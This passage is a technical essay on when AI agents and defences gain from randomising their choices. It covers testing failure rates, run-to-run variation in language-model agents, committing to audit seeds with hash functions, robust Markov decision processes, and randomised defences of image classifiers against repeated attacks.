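Testing alone cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming it by testing would take about 3 billion hours without such an error, or 342 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers have to argue from the design instead, which is easier if they can trace a single path from each input to each output.

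Randomised policies are much easier to test when the random device has few possible results. In the example with three roads and two checkpoints, ARMOR has only three pairs of roads to choose from, and an inspector can examine each pair once. A developer could limit the possible results in the same way by making a system pick its seed from a fixed list of 1,000. One run with each seed would then show everything the system could do on a given input, whereas a system that used fresh seeds could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent after 1,000 runs without a failure.

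The advantage of a deterministic policy is also limited, because one successful run shows only what the policy does on the input tested. A slightly different input may produce a different action. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on five rewordings of each task's instructions that kept the meaning, and found that many models were sensitive to the wording. A travel agent program that can book a flight for "Friday morning" might fail on "Friday AM".

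Suppose the tester instead picks *n* inputs at random from those the agent will meet in use, runs each one once and sees no failures. The failure rate in use is then below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence, whether the policy is deterministic or randomised. This bound applies to the share of inputs on which a deterministic policy always fails, or to a randomised policy's average failure rate over both inputs and random draws. Making the policy deterministic therefore does not reduce the number of tests needed to bound how often the agent will fail in everyday use.

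Consistency affects who suffers an agent's failures. An agent with a 60 per cent success rate might always succeed at the same 60 per cent of tasks, or it might succeed at each task 60 per cent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues consider the first kind far more manageable, since its operator can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else. However, a user with one of those tasks gains nothing by trying again.

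### How much language models vary

Agents built on language models can give different results in identical runs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on the same 50 professional tasks and graded every result as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The grade changed between runs on 18 per cent of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest share, and on 46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest.

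On a second set of 66 tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, the grade changed on 27 to 42 per cent of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of these tasks on its first run but failed 21 of those at least once in later runs. A developer who tested it only once would have counted all 43 as successes.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of instability. When Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks, the grade changed on 25 per cent of them. The 46 per cent figure came from separate runs, under the same settings, on 50 of those tasks chosen at random.

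An agent's overall score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks are not. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a coding agent on 32 scenarios, in which its overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time and failed one every time, but its result on the other 16 changed from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks, using three models in various set-ups. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical attempts at the whole set. A difference that size can make one model look better than another by luck, but someone with a single task would notice far more variation.

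Scores can also miss differences in what an agent does. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on the same patient records and instructions in a simulated hospital system. At a temperature of 0.7, one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, placed orders in 43 of 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, the runs that placed orders differed in a medical code, a recorded value, a dose or the substance to measure. Yet in 22 of the 43, all five runs received the same failing mark. The model passed only 18 per cent of its runs, and Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that their rates do not generalise to other systems.

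Some variation is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports on six models run ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools an agent used and 0.69 for the details it entered into them. The agents were right 90 per cent of the time when their tool sequences were stable and 61 per cent when they were not, but variation in the details had no detectable effect. Searching a contact list for "alice" instead of "Alice" makes no difference, but changing a dose could injure a patient. An auditor must decide which differences matter before counting them.

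More capable models are not reliably more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and scored each model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half of them succeed. The airline's agent would score 0.04 if approving the refund was correct. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs can vary more.

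### Why the same request gets different answers

Language models usually choose each word, or part of a word, by a random draw. With the temperature set to 0, the model always takes the most likely option instead. But Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at temperature 0. In one set-up, the share of programming tasks a model solved ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent across ten attempts.

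A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most probable next word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, identifies the main cause as variation in the number of other people using the same server. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. For example, a computer that adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and it may split up long sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. The tiny differences that result can reverse the order of two words with nearly equal probabilities. The model then picks a different word, and the rest of its answer builds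 on that word.

Thinking Machines sent a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, the units of text that the model produces one at a time. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Like the accidental slips in the trap game, this variation offers no guarantee against an adversary, but it has the drawbacks of a random policy. In the formula *a* = *f*(*z*, *ε*), the noise *ε* now includes the load that other users put on the server, and a user who wants to replay an answer cannot record that load.

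Engineers can remove this variation by making the computer add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the method was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, using code that the company had not fully optimised. Bellibatlu and colleagues found their system exactly reproducible at temperature 0, perhaps because they ran it locally, where other users' requests could not change the batches.

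Removing deliberate random sampling can make a model perform worse. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4 per cent of the programming tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4 per cent at temperature 0. Another did about equally well at 0.2 and 0. A developer whose model works better with sampling may prefer to keep the random draws and record them.

### Recording the draw

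A program can generate all its random numbers from a single starting number, called a seed. If the rest of the computation is deterministic, an engineer who knows the seed, the input and the exact version of the software can replay everything the system did. If the agent uses websites or other programs, the engineer also needs a record of their responses.

Recording the random seed makes failures much easier to study. If a system fails once in 1,000 runs on some input, an engineer needs 1,000 runs on average to reproduce the failure without the seed, but only one with it. The seed is less useful for checking a repair. Almost any change to a language model changes what it does with a given seed, so the repaired system may avoid the failure on that seed by luck. To show that the failure rate is now below 1 in 1,000, the engineer still needs about 3,000 runs with fresh seeds and no failures.

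A random seed also can't reproduce what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures happen because nobody was clear about who should check what, and a perfect replay of the software wouldn't reveal that.

A recorded seed does not prove that the operator was honest. Suppose a tax office audits 1 per cent of returns at random, and an official wants to audit a rival. The official can try seeds until the program selects the rival, which takes about 100 attempts on average and a moment of computer time, and then record only the last seed. An investigator who replays the draw will find that the program worked correctly.

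### Committing to a seed in advance

The office can prevent this by committing to its seed before anyone knows what result it will produce. To do so, it needs a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to work out a long random number from its fingerprint or to find two sets of data with the same fingerprint.

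1. The office numbers the returns from 1 to 10,000. It publishes the selection rule and the fingerprint of the numbered list.
2. It picks a secret random number *s*, 256 bits long, and publishes the fingerprint *c* = *H*(*s*).
3. On a date fixed in advance, an independent body draws another number, *r*, in front of witnesses and publishes it.
4. For each return *i*, the office computes *H*(*s*, *r*, *i*) and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. It audits the return if that number is below 0.01.
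5. When the audits are over, the office publishes *s*. Anyone can check that *H*(*s*) equals *c*. An inspector with access to the list can check its fingerprint, repeat the calculation for all 10,000 returns and compare the results with the audits that took place.

The rule selects about 100 returns on average. An office that needs exactly 100 could audit the returns with the 100 lowest numbers.

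The fingerprint in step 2 stops the official from changing *s* after seeing *r*. The public number *r* stops the official from testing different values of *s* beforehand, because nobody can tell what *s* will select until *r* exists. The fingerprint of the list stops the official from renumbering the returns after step 3 to give the rival a number that will be selected. Because *s* stays secret until step 5, taxpayers know their chance of an audit but not the result, as in the middle row of the trap game's table. If the seed leaked or someone guessed it, taxpayers could learn the result early, and the office would lose the protection that their uncertainty provides.

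The office might still refuse to publish *s*. If it could abandon a draw it disliked and redraw without penalty, one extra draw would raise the chance of auditing the rival from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent, and further draws would raise it more. So the rules need to treat a missing *s* as a violation, or require the office to leave a copy with someone else.

If police who draw new checkpoints every morning used one seed for the whole year, they couldn't reveal it to prove that yesterday's draw was honest without giving away tomorrow's. They could instead commit to a separate seed for each day, or use a verifiable random function, a cryptographic tool with a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key turns each date into a random-looking number and a proof. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to check that this is the only number the secret key could have produced for that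 date, but can't predict the next day's number. The police would have to publish the public key in advance and include a later public number such as *r* in the calculation, so that they couldn't search for a key that gave the draws they wanted.

Citizens may find a physical lottery, such as Brazil's public draw for municipal audits, easier to trust than a hash function. The government doesn't need to keep the result secret, because auditors examine money that mayors have already spent.

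These methods check that the operator followed the published probabilities, not that the probabilities were sensible or fair. A tax office could audit 10 per cent of returns from one district and 0.1 per cent from another and still pass every check. The inspector must also be able to run the selection rule. That is easy with a hash function and a list, but a company may be unwilling to let outsiders run its language model.

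### What an audit cannot recover

Even with a perfect record of the draw, people can't know in advance what will happen to them. A taxpayer who knows that the chance of an audit is 1 per cent still doesn't know whether to set aside a week in June for the auditors. The tax office can't warn honest taxpayers without also warning dishonest ones.

When nobody hostile is watching, the agent can announce the result of its random draw before acting on it. A robot that chose its side of the aisle at random could flash a light on that side before moving, and a worker who saw the light in time would be as safe as with a robot that always kept right. But without a hostile observer, the robot has no reason to choose at random.

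Randomness also removes the reason for treating one case differently from another. The tax office can explain why it audits 1 per cent of returns and why it chooses them at random. But if a taxpayer asks why it audited her and not her neighbour, it can only show her two random numbers, hers below 0.01 and her neighbour's above it. She has no mistake to correct, and she learns nothing about how to avoid an audit next year. On appeal, a judge could check whether the office followed its procedure, but couldn't review its judgement of her return, because it made none.

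A deterministic policy makes decisions repeatable, but people can explain them only if they also understand the rule behind them. A large neural network that always recommends drug A for the same test results is reproducible, but the doctor using it may have no idea which results mattered or why. A patient might get a better explanation from a hospital that says it considers two drugs equally promising and chose between them at random.

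## Can harm be placed on each action separately?

A random draw makes an agent harder to predict, test and explain, so it has to reduce harm enough to justify those drawbacks. When an adversary knows the policy but not the draw, whether the draw can reduce harm that much depends on how the harms of the different actions are related.

Suppose an agent has two actions that look alike, and a harmful action does 1 unit of harm. If exactly one of them is harmful, choosing by a fair coin halves the worst-case expected harm, as in the trap game. If both can be harmful at once, the agent may do 1 unit of harm however it chooses.

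The same is true when the amounts of harm are unequal. In this table, the first action does 3 units of harm if it is harmful, and the second does 5.

| What the adversary can do | Always take the first | Always take the second | Take the first with probability 5/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make either action harmful, but not both | 3 | 5 | 1.875 |
| Make both actions harmful | 3 | 5 | 3.75 |

If only one action can be harmful, the best random draw makes the adversary's two options equally good, since 5/8 × 3 = 3/8 × 5 = 1.875. If both can be harmful, these two amounts add up to 3.75, and the agent should take the first action every time.

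Some cases fall in between. If up to *k* of ten similar actions are traps, a uniform random draw hits one with probability at most *k*/10, while a fixed choice may be certain to hit one. Randomizing helps a lot when *k* is 1, very little when *k* is 9, and not at all when *k* is 10.

Write *π*(*a*) for the probability that the agent takes action *a*. An adversary who can set each action's cost separately will set every cost to its maximum, so the worst-case expected cost is

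Σₐ *π*(*a*) × (highest possible cost of *a*).

This is a weighted average of the actions' worst cases, so choosing at random can't do better than always taking the action with the smallest worst case. The Bayesian linearity proof works here too, with worst cases in place of expected costs. An adversary who sees which action is drawn before setting the cost can do the same harm as one who doesn't, because it only needs to raise the cost of that action.

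### Repeated decisions

A similar result holds for agents that make many decisions in a row. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in one of several states, and the agent takes an action and collects a reward, which can be negative. The state and the action determine the probability of each next state. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a hospital, the states might be a patient's conditions and the actions might be treatments.

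In a robust Markov decision process, the agent has only a list of plausible transition probabilities, and the optimal policy is the one with the best worst case over that list.

The list is called sa-rectangular if the adversary can pick the probabilities separately for every state *s* and action *a*. It could then make both drugs work badly at once. The list is s-rectangular if the adversary's choices are separate for different states but may be linked across the actions in one state. For example, if a disease has two strains, each resistant to a different drug, choosing the strain determines how well both drugs work. The name comes from geometry, because any horizontal position in a rectangle can be paired with any vertical one, just as the adversary's separate choices can be combined freely.

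Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, studied the first kind of list in 2005. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that with this kind of list, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) proves the same for an agent that is judged by its average reward over an endless run. With an s-rectangular list, the optimal policy may have to randomise.

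### The idea of the proof

Suppose we already knew the worst-case value *v*(*s*′) of being in each next state *s*′. The worst-case value of taking action *a* now would be

*q*(*a*) = min over *p* of Σ *p*(*s*′) [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γv*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the reward and *p* ranges over the plausible transition probabilities for that action. If the adversary's choices are separate, it can hold every action down to its own *q*(*a*) at the same time. A draw is then worth the weighted average of the *q*'s, which is never more than the largest of them.

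We can find *v* by guessing a value for every state, replacing each guess with the largest *q* in that state, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most *γ*, so with *γ* = 0.9, less than 1 per cent of the original error remains after 50 rounds. The agent then takes the action with the largest *q* in each state.

Memory doesn't help the agent either. The adversary's worst choices form an ordinary planning problem with known probabilities, and the policy we just found is the best one for that problem. No other policy does better against those choices, so none can have a better worst case. Grand-Clément points out that the adversary never has to adapt to the agent's policy here, so it gains nothing from knowing that policy.

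When the actions are linked, the adversary may be unable to make them all as bad as possible at once. The worst case of a random choice among them can then be better than the average of their separate worst cases, and the agent has to solve a small game like Hider's in each state.

Grand-Clément also proves a converse. Suppose the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within one state are linked, and they stay linked even if we also allow every average of its options. Then, for some rewards, a uniform draw in that state beats every deterministic policy. The proof uses rewards for which each action, taken alone, has a worst case of exactly 0, so a deterministic policy can guarantee only 0. No single choice by the adversary brings all the actions down to 0 together, so the uniform draw guarantees more.

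### Randomising once and then learning

In Grand-Clément's example of an agent that keeps returning to a starting point, a single number *p* links the two actions. The first action leads to the good state with probability *p*, and the second with probability 1 − *p*. The adversary sets *p* to 0 or 1 before the first visit.

A stationary policy is one that ignores the past. If such a policy takes the first action with probability *x*, it reaches the good state on each visit with probability

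*xp* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*).

This is *x* if *p* is 1, and 1 − *x* if *p* is 0. The smaller of the two is largest at *x* = 1/2, so the best stationary policy is to toss a fair coin every time. If each action had its own *p*, the adversary could set *p* to 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, and no policy would ever reach the good state.

An agent with memory needs to toss the coin only on the first visit, because it learns *p* from the result. If the good state gives a reward of 1 and *γ* is 0.9, tossing a coin on every visit guarantees a total discounted reward of 2.37, while tossing it once and then using *p* guarantees 4.29. An agent that knew *p* from the start would get 4.74.

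Learning improves the guarantee this much only because *p* has just two possible values and never changes. The table shows the worst-case expected number of bad outcomes in ten visits under three assumptions. "Follow the first result" means repeating the first visit's action on every later visit if it turned out well, and taking the other action on every later visit if it didn't.

| Policy | *p* is 0 or 1, set once | *p* is anything from 0 to 1, set once | *p* is 0 or 1, set again before each visit |
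|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the same action | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate between the actions | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Toss a coin on every visit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed first action, then follow the first result | 1 | 5.01 | 10 |
| Toss a coin on the first visit, then follow the first result | 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 |

In the middle column, the adversary can set *p* to 1/2. Both actions then lead to the good state half the time, so there is nothing useful to learn. Following the first result is still sensible, because it does as well as the coin in the worst case and better for any other *p*. With *p* = 0.9, it reaches the good state on 82 per cent of later visits, compared with 50 per cent for the coin. Alternating has the same guarantee as the coin and needs no random device.

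In the last column, the adversary can make the action that worked on the first visit fail on every later visit, so the agent can't rely on what it learned and has to keep choosing at random.

### Links that don't help

Choosing between actions at random doesn't help merely because their harms share a cause. Suppose a firm has two plans for shipping parcels. The first sends 70 per cent with carrier X and the rest with carrier Y, while the second sends 20 per cent with X and the rest with Y. Carrier X may lose up to 10 per cent of its parcels, and Y up to 4 per cent. The plans' losses are linked because both use the same carriers. But both plans lose the most parcels when both carriers do. The first then loses 8.2 per cent and the second 5.2 per cent, so the firm should always use the second.

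Grand-Clément proves that such shared factors can be treated as if the adversary chose separately for each action, provided that the factors vary independently and the reward at each step doesn't depend on the next state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls this kind of result surprising, because researchers had introduced shared factors to avoid the pessimism of separate choices.

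If only one carrier could be bad at a time, and the other then lost nothing, a draw would help. The second plan's worst case would be 3.2 per cent, and using the first plan with probability 0.17 would lower that to 2.86 per cent. A draw can also help when the same outcome is good for one action and bad for another. Both bets on Ellsberg's unknown urn depend on the same balls, but a red ball wins one bet and loses the other, so tossing Raiffa's coin to choose between them helps.

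Links between states can matter too. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an unknown *p* between 0 and 1 affects two states, and the agent is equally likely to start in either. In the first state, its best action earns 1 − *p*. In the second, it can accept 0 or make a bet that earns 2*p* − 1 on average. An agent that was sure to start in the second state would refuse the bet, which could lose 1. But the bet earns the most when *p* is 1, which is when the first state earns the least. If the agent always refuses the bet or always makes it, its worst-case average is 0. If it makes the bet with probability 1/2, its average is 1/4 whatever *p* is.

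Such links make the problem much harder to solve. Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Analysts therefore have a practical reason to assume that harms are separate. If they assume this for every state and action, they will always find that a deterministic policy is good enough.

### Patrols, skis and quantilizers

The defender with one patrol and two targets benefits from choosing at random because there is only one attack, and guarding either target does badly if the attacker strikes the other. If attackers struck both on the same day, guarding A with probability *p* would have an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. This is lowest at *p* = 1, so the defender should guard A every day and lose 4.

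In ski rental, the cost of every rule depends on one unknown, the length of the season, but that alone doesn't make it useful to choose a rule at random. If skis cost two days' rent, buying at once costs 2 in any season, and every other rule costs at least 3 in a long one, so a skier who wants the lowest worst-case bill should buy at once. A random choice helps only when the skier compares each rule's cost with that of the best plan for a season of that length. It helps then because buying at once looks bad in a short season, renting first looks bad in a long one, and no season is both.

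Regret can link the actions in the same way. Suppose each of two actions may cause anywhere from 0 to 1 unit of harm, independently of the other. Every policy then has a worst-case expected harm of 1. But the less harmful action always has a regret of 0, so at most one action can have positive regret. Choosing by a fair coin has a maximum expected regret of 1/2, compared with 1 for either fixed choice. This is why the health agency with an old treatment and a new one divides its patients between them if it minimises maximum regret, but gives everyone the old treatment under maximin.

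For a quantilizer, the limit *C* on the base distribution's expected hidden cost links the costs of different actions. If the adversary puts a large cost on one action, less of that limit is left for the others. If the designers knew only that no action could cost more than some maximum, the adversary could set every action's cost to the maximum, and all policies would have the same worst case.

### How a designer could tell

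A designer can write down the circumstances in which each action does the most harm, then check whether they could all occur together. For a model drawn as a diagram of states and arrows, Grand-Clément suggests checking visually whether the harms are separate. They are separate if the transitions for different actions share no unknown numbers and no constraint connects one action's unknown numbers to another's.

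The best evidence that only one of the actions can fail at a time is a known mechanism, such as an attacker with the resources for only one attack, or a disease that must be one of two strains. A power cut or a market crash, by contrast, can make every action fail at once. A single past incident in which all the actions would have failed refutes the claim.

Ordinary records may not reveal such incidents, because they usually show only the result of the action the agent took. If each of two actions failed half the times the agent tried it, exactly one of them may fail every time, or both may fail together half the time. Choosing by coin flip would protect the agent only under the first possibility. To tell the two apart, the designer has to see the results of both actions in the same situation, for example by running them on two copies of a simulation. If 300 such pairs, chosen at random,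 include no joint failure, the designer can rule out a joint failure rate above about 1 per cent, but not an adversary who causes joint failures on purpose.

The way an analyst describes statistical error can also link the harms of different actions. Suppose separate trials suggest that two drugs each fail 20 per cent of patients, with a possible error of 10 percentage points. If the analyst gives each drug its own margin, both may fail 30 per cent of patients, and choosing between them by coin toss leaves the worst case at 30 per cent. If the analyst instead limits the total error for the two drugs to 10 points, the coin toss lowers the worst case to 25 per cent. The drugs and the data are the same either way, so an analyst who limits the total error needs a reason to believe that the two estimates can't both be 10 points too low.

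Once the designer has a list of plausible harms, a computer can often compare the best deterministic policy with the best randomised one. Sometimes they are equally good even though the actions are linked. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) cites work by Li and Shapiro that identifies such cases by looking for saddle points. The comparison also shows how much a ban on randomising would worsen the worst case. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, note that randomised policies may be inappropriate in health care because of fairness and ethical concerns. If the harms are separate, a hospital can use a deterministic policy without making its worst case any worse.

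If the evidence is unclear, the designer can compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose the designer of the agent whose actions cost 3 and 5 wrongly assumes that only one can be harmful. The agent takes the first with probability 5/8, and the designer expects a worst-case expected cost of 1.875. It is actually 3.75, and always taking the first action would have kept it to 3. If the designer wrongly assumes that both can be harmful, the agent always takes the first action and has a worst-case cost of 3, when randomizing would have lowered it to 1.875. The second mistake adds more to the worst-case cost here, but that cost is still no higher than the designer expected. If both actions cost 3, the designer can use a fair coin under either assumption. Its worst-case expected cost is 1.5 if only one action can be harmful and 3, the same as a fixed choice, if both can.

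## What the adversary can see, and how often it can try

Even if only one action can be harmful at a time, choosing at random protects an agent only if the adversary doesn't learn the result too soon. Over a series of decisions, the adversary may see some draws but not others, and it may be able to keep trying until a draw favors it.

### Three kinds of adversary

For algorithms that answer one request at a time, Ben-David and colleagues compare the algorithm's cost with the adversary's cost of answering the same requests. An oblivious adversary fixes every request in advance and answers them knowing the whole sequence. Adaptive adversaries see the algorithm's earlier answers. An adaptive online adversary must answer each request as soon as it makes it, while an adaptive offline adversary waits until the end and then finds the lowest-cost way to have answered them all.

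The table gives competitive ratios for the paging problem, for a computer whose fast memory holds 100 pages.

| Adversary | Best fixed rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 100 | 5.19 (McGeoch and Sleator's algorithm) |
| Adaptive online | 100 | 100 (throw out a random page) |
| Adaptive offline | 100 | 519 (throw out a random page) |

The fixed rule has the same ratio in every row because its answers are predictable anyway.

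The earlier case of 101 pages shows where 519 comes from. A computer that knew the requests in advance would fault only once in the time the adversary takes to request every page. An adaptive adversary sees which page the computer throws out and requests it next, so every request causes a fault. If the computer throws out the least recently used page, the adversary requests every page in about 100 requests. If the computer throws out a random page, the adversary often returns to pages it has already requested, and needs 100 × *H*₁₀₀, or about 519, requests on average. Random choice therefore makes the ratio about five times worse.

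Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomising never improves the best ratio an algorithm can guarantee against adaptive offline adversaries. The proof treats the requests and answers as a game in which both sides see every move. The adversary wins if the algorithm's cost exceeds a given ratio times the cost of the best plan.

If the adversary has a strategy that wins against every possible series of answers, it wins whatever random choices the algorithm makes, so the randomised algorithm can't achieve the ratio even on average. If the adversary has no such strategy, then whatever it requests, at least one answer leaves it without a sure win, and a deterministic algorithm that always gives such an answer never loses.

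Randomising can help only to a limited extent against an adaptive online adversary. Suppose algorithm *G* has a ratio of *c* against this adversary, algorithm *H* has a ratio of *d* against an oblivious one, and the adversary uses *H* to answer its own requests. *G*'s loss is then at most *c* times *H*'s. The requests depend on *G*'s draws but not on *H*'s, so *H*'s loss is at most *d* times that of the best plan. *G* therefore has a ratio of at most *cd* even against an adaptive offline adversary, which implies that some deterministic algorithm also has a ratio of at most *cd*. Any ratio that holds against adaptive online adversaries also holds against oblivious ones, so *d* need not exceed *c*. A randomised algorithm with a ratio of 10 against adaptive online adversaries therefore implies a deterministic one with a ratio of at most 100.

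The proof doesn't show how to find the deterministic algorithm. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game by Deng and Mahajan in which a computable randomised algorithm can match the best plan, but no computable deterministic algorithm has a finite competitive ratio.

The result also applies only if the agent sees each request before answering it. In the repeated trap game, the agent has to draw first, so a fresh draw in each round still protects it. Fresh draws protect airport police in the same way, because an attacker who has watched every past checkpoint still doesn't know where tomorrow's will be.

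### What hiding the agent's state is worth

An adversary that can't see a random draw may still see its effects, such as an empty shelf. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm with limited stock and an adversary that sees what is left and chooses which type of customer comes next. The firm sees the customer's type before deciding what to offer, so, as in the chess-like game, some deterministic policy gives the firm the best guarantee.

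Write *q*(*s*, *b*) for the most the firm can expect to earn if it has stock *s* and a customer of type *b* comes next. If the adversary sees the stock, the firm can guarantee the average over *s* of

min_*b* *q*(*s*, *b*).

If the adversary knows only how likely each level of stock is, it has to choose one type for all of them. The firm can then guarantee

min_*b* (average over *s* of *q*(*s*, *b*)),

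which is at least as much. The two are equal only if a single type of customer is the worst for every level of stock that might occur.

Suppose a shop can keep either a red coat or a blue one for its last customer. It earns 10 if the customer wants that colour and 2 otherwise. If the shop always keeps the red coat, an adversary who knows this sends someone who wants blue, and the shop earns 2 whether or not it hides the coat. If it chooses by tossing a coin and hides the coat in a back room, it earns 6 on average. If it tosses a coin but puts the coat in the window, the adversary sees it and sends someone who wants the other colour, so the shop earns 2 again. Tossing the coin therefore raises the shop's average earnings by 4, but only if the adversary can't see the coat before choosing the customer.

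Wang and colleagues also measured how much a firm gains by planning for an adversary who sees its stock. In a small retail problem, a standard rule earned 93.5 per cent of the highest revenue that any policy could guarantee, while their trained policy earned 99.9 per cent. The standard rule began by offering only a scarce, expensive product, so the adversary sent customers who preferred a cheaper one. Some of them bought the expensive product, and when the sixth of nine periods began, only 7 per cent of it was left for the customers who valued it most. A trained policy that offered both products from the start still had 21 per cent left. In a small problem about sharing capacity between orders, another standard rule earned 75.0 per cent of the highest guaranteed revenue.

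These percentages compare policies with the best achievable guarantee. As with regret, a comparison with the best plan in hindsight can mislead when the adversary adapts. Suppose a firm has one item and the first customer offers 0.1 for it. If the firm sells, a second customer arrives who would have paid 1. If it waits, the second customer offers nothing. The firm should sell, but it then appears to have earned only a tenth of what it could have, because the comparison assumes that the second customer would still have offered 1 if the firm had waited.

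### Repeated attempts

An adversary that never sees a draw can still wait for a favourable one. If a random defence fails with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier attempts, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a defence has one weak spot, drawn from 100 equally likely places, and an attack succeeds if it hits that spot. The defender can redraw the spot after every attempt, or draw it once and keep it. The table shows the chance that the attacker has succeeded at least once.

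| Attempts | New draw every time | One draw, attacker repeats the same attack | One draw, attacker tries each place in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% | 100% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 1% | 100% |

Keeping one draw is much better than making new draws if the attacker can only repeat the same attack, but worse if the attacker can search for the weak spot. Once the attacker finds it, every later attack succeeds, whereas with new draws each later attack succeeds only 1 per cent of the time.

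The formula assumes that failure costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each failed attempt leads to capture with probability *d*, and the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens. The chance of ever succeeding is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying until caught has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding first if every failure leads to capture, 9 per cent if one failure in ten does, and 50 per cent if one in 100 does. An attacker who is never caught will eventually succeed. A defence that fails 1 per cent of the time may therefore be excellent at an airport checkpoint, where police arrest anyone they find with a bomb, and almost useless as a spam filter that a spammer can test all day.

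A small cost per attempt can help the defender even if nobody catches the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, so a $1 attempt is worthwhile only if success is worth more than $100. The defender can raise that threshold by charging for attempts, slowing them down or limiting their number.

### Randomised image classifiers

Researchers have studied repeated attacks most closely in programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make such a program mislabel a picture by making changes too small for a person to notice. Some defences add random noise to each picture before labelling it, and others choose at random among several labelling programs.

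*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) treats the problem as a zero-sum game and shows that, for any deterministic defence, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. For example, suppose an attacker can alter a picture to fool either of two classifiers, but no single alteration fools both. The attacker always succeeds if they know which classifier the defender uses, but only half the time if the defender tosses a coin to choose one for each picture.

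That guarantee is for a single attempt. An attacker who can submit the same picture ten times has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting past the coin toss at least once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They studied randomised smoothing, a defence that labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. More copies make the vote steadier, but even with the usual 100, the defence did worse against an attacker who kept submitting the same picture than a version that used the same noise every time.

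Lucas and colleagues also tested fresh and fixed noise against attackers who used full knowledge of the classifier to design their alterations. Randomised smoothing was about as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise, as long as it used at least five copies. A second defence also did about equally well with either. But DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating model, labelled 88 per cent of pictures correctly under attack with fresh noise and only 67 per cent with fixed noise.

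Lucas and colleagues argue that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning. Their broader claim that holding the noise fixed does little harm is hard to reconcile with a loss of 21 percentage points. However, cycling through just three noise patterns worked as well as fresh noise. Such a cycle is easy to predict, so the changing noise may only have disrupted the standard attack they used. An attacker who knew the cycle might have done better.

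Attackers can also cancel much of the noise by averaging the results of repeated queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that this kind of attack succeeded almost 80 per cent of the time against one older random defence and 70 per cent against two others. The paper's own defence, which multiplies all the classifier's scores by the same random positive number, reduced the attacker's success rate by at least about 45 per cent. This scaling doesn't change which label scores highest, so it hides information from attackers without giving them a new chance of a wrong label with each query.

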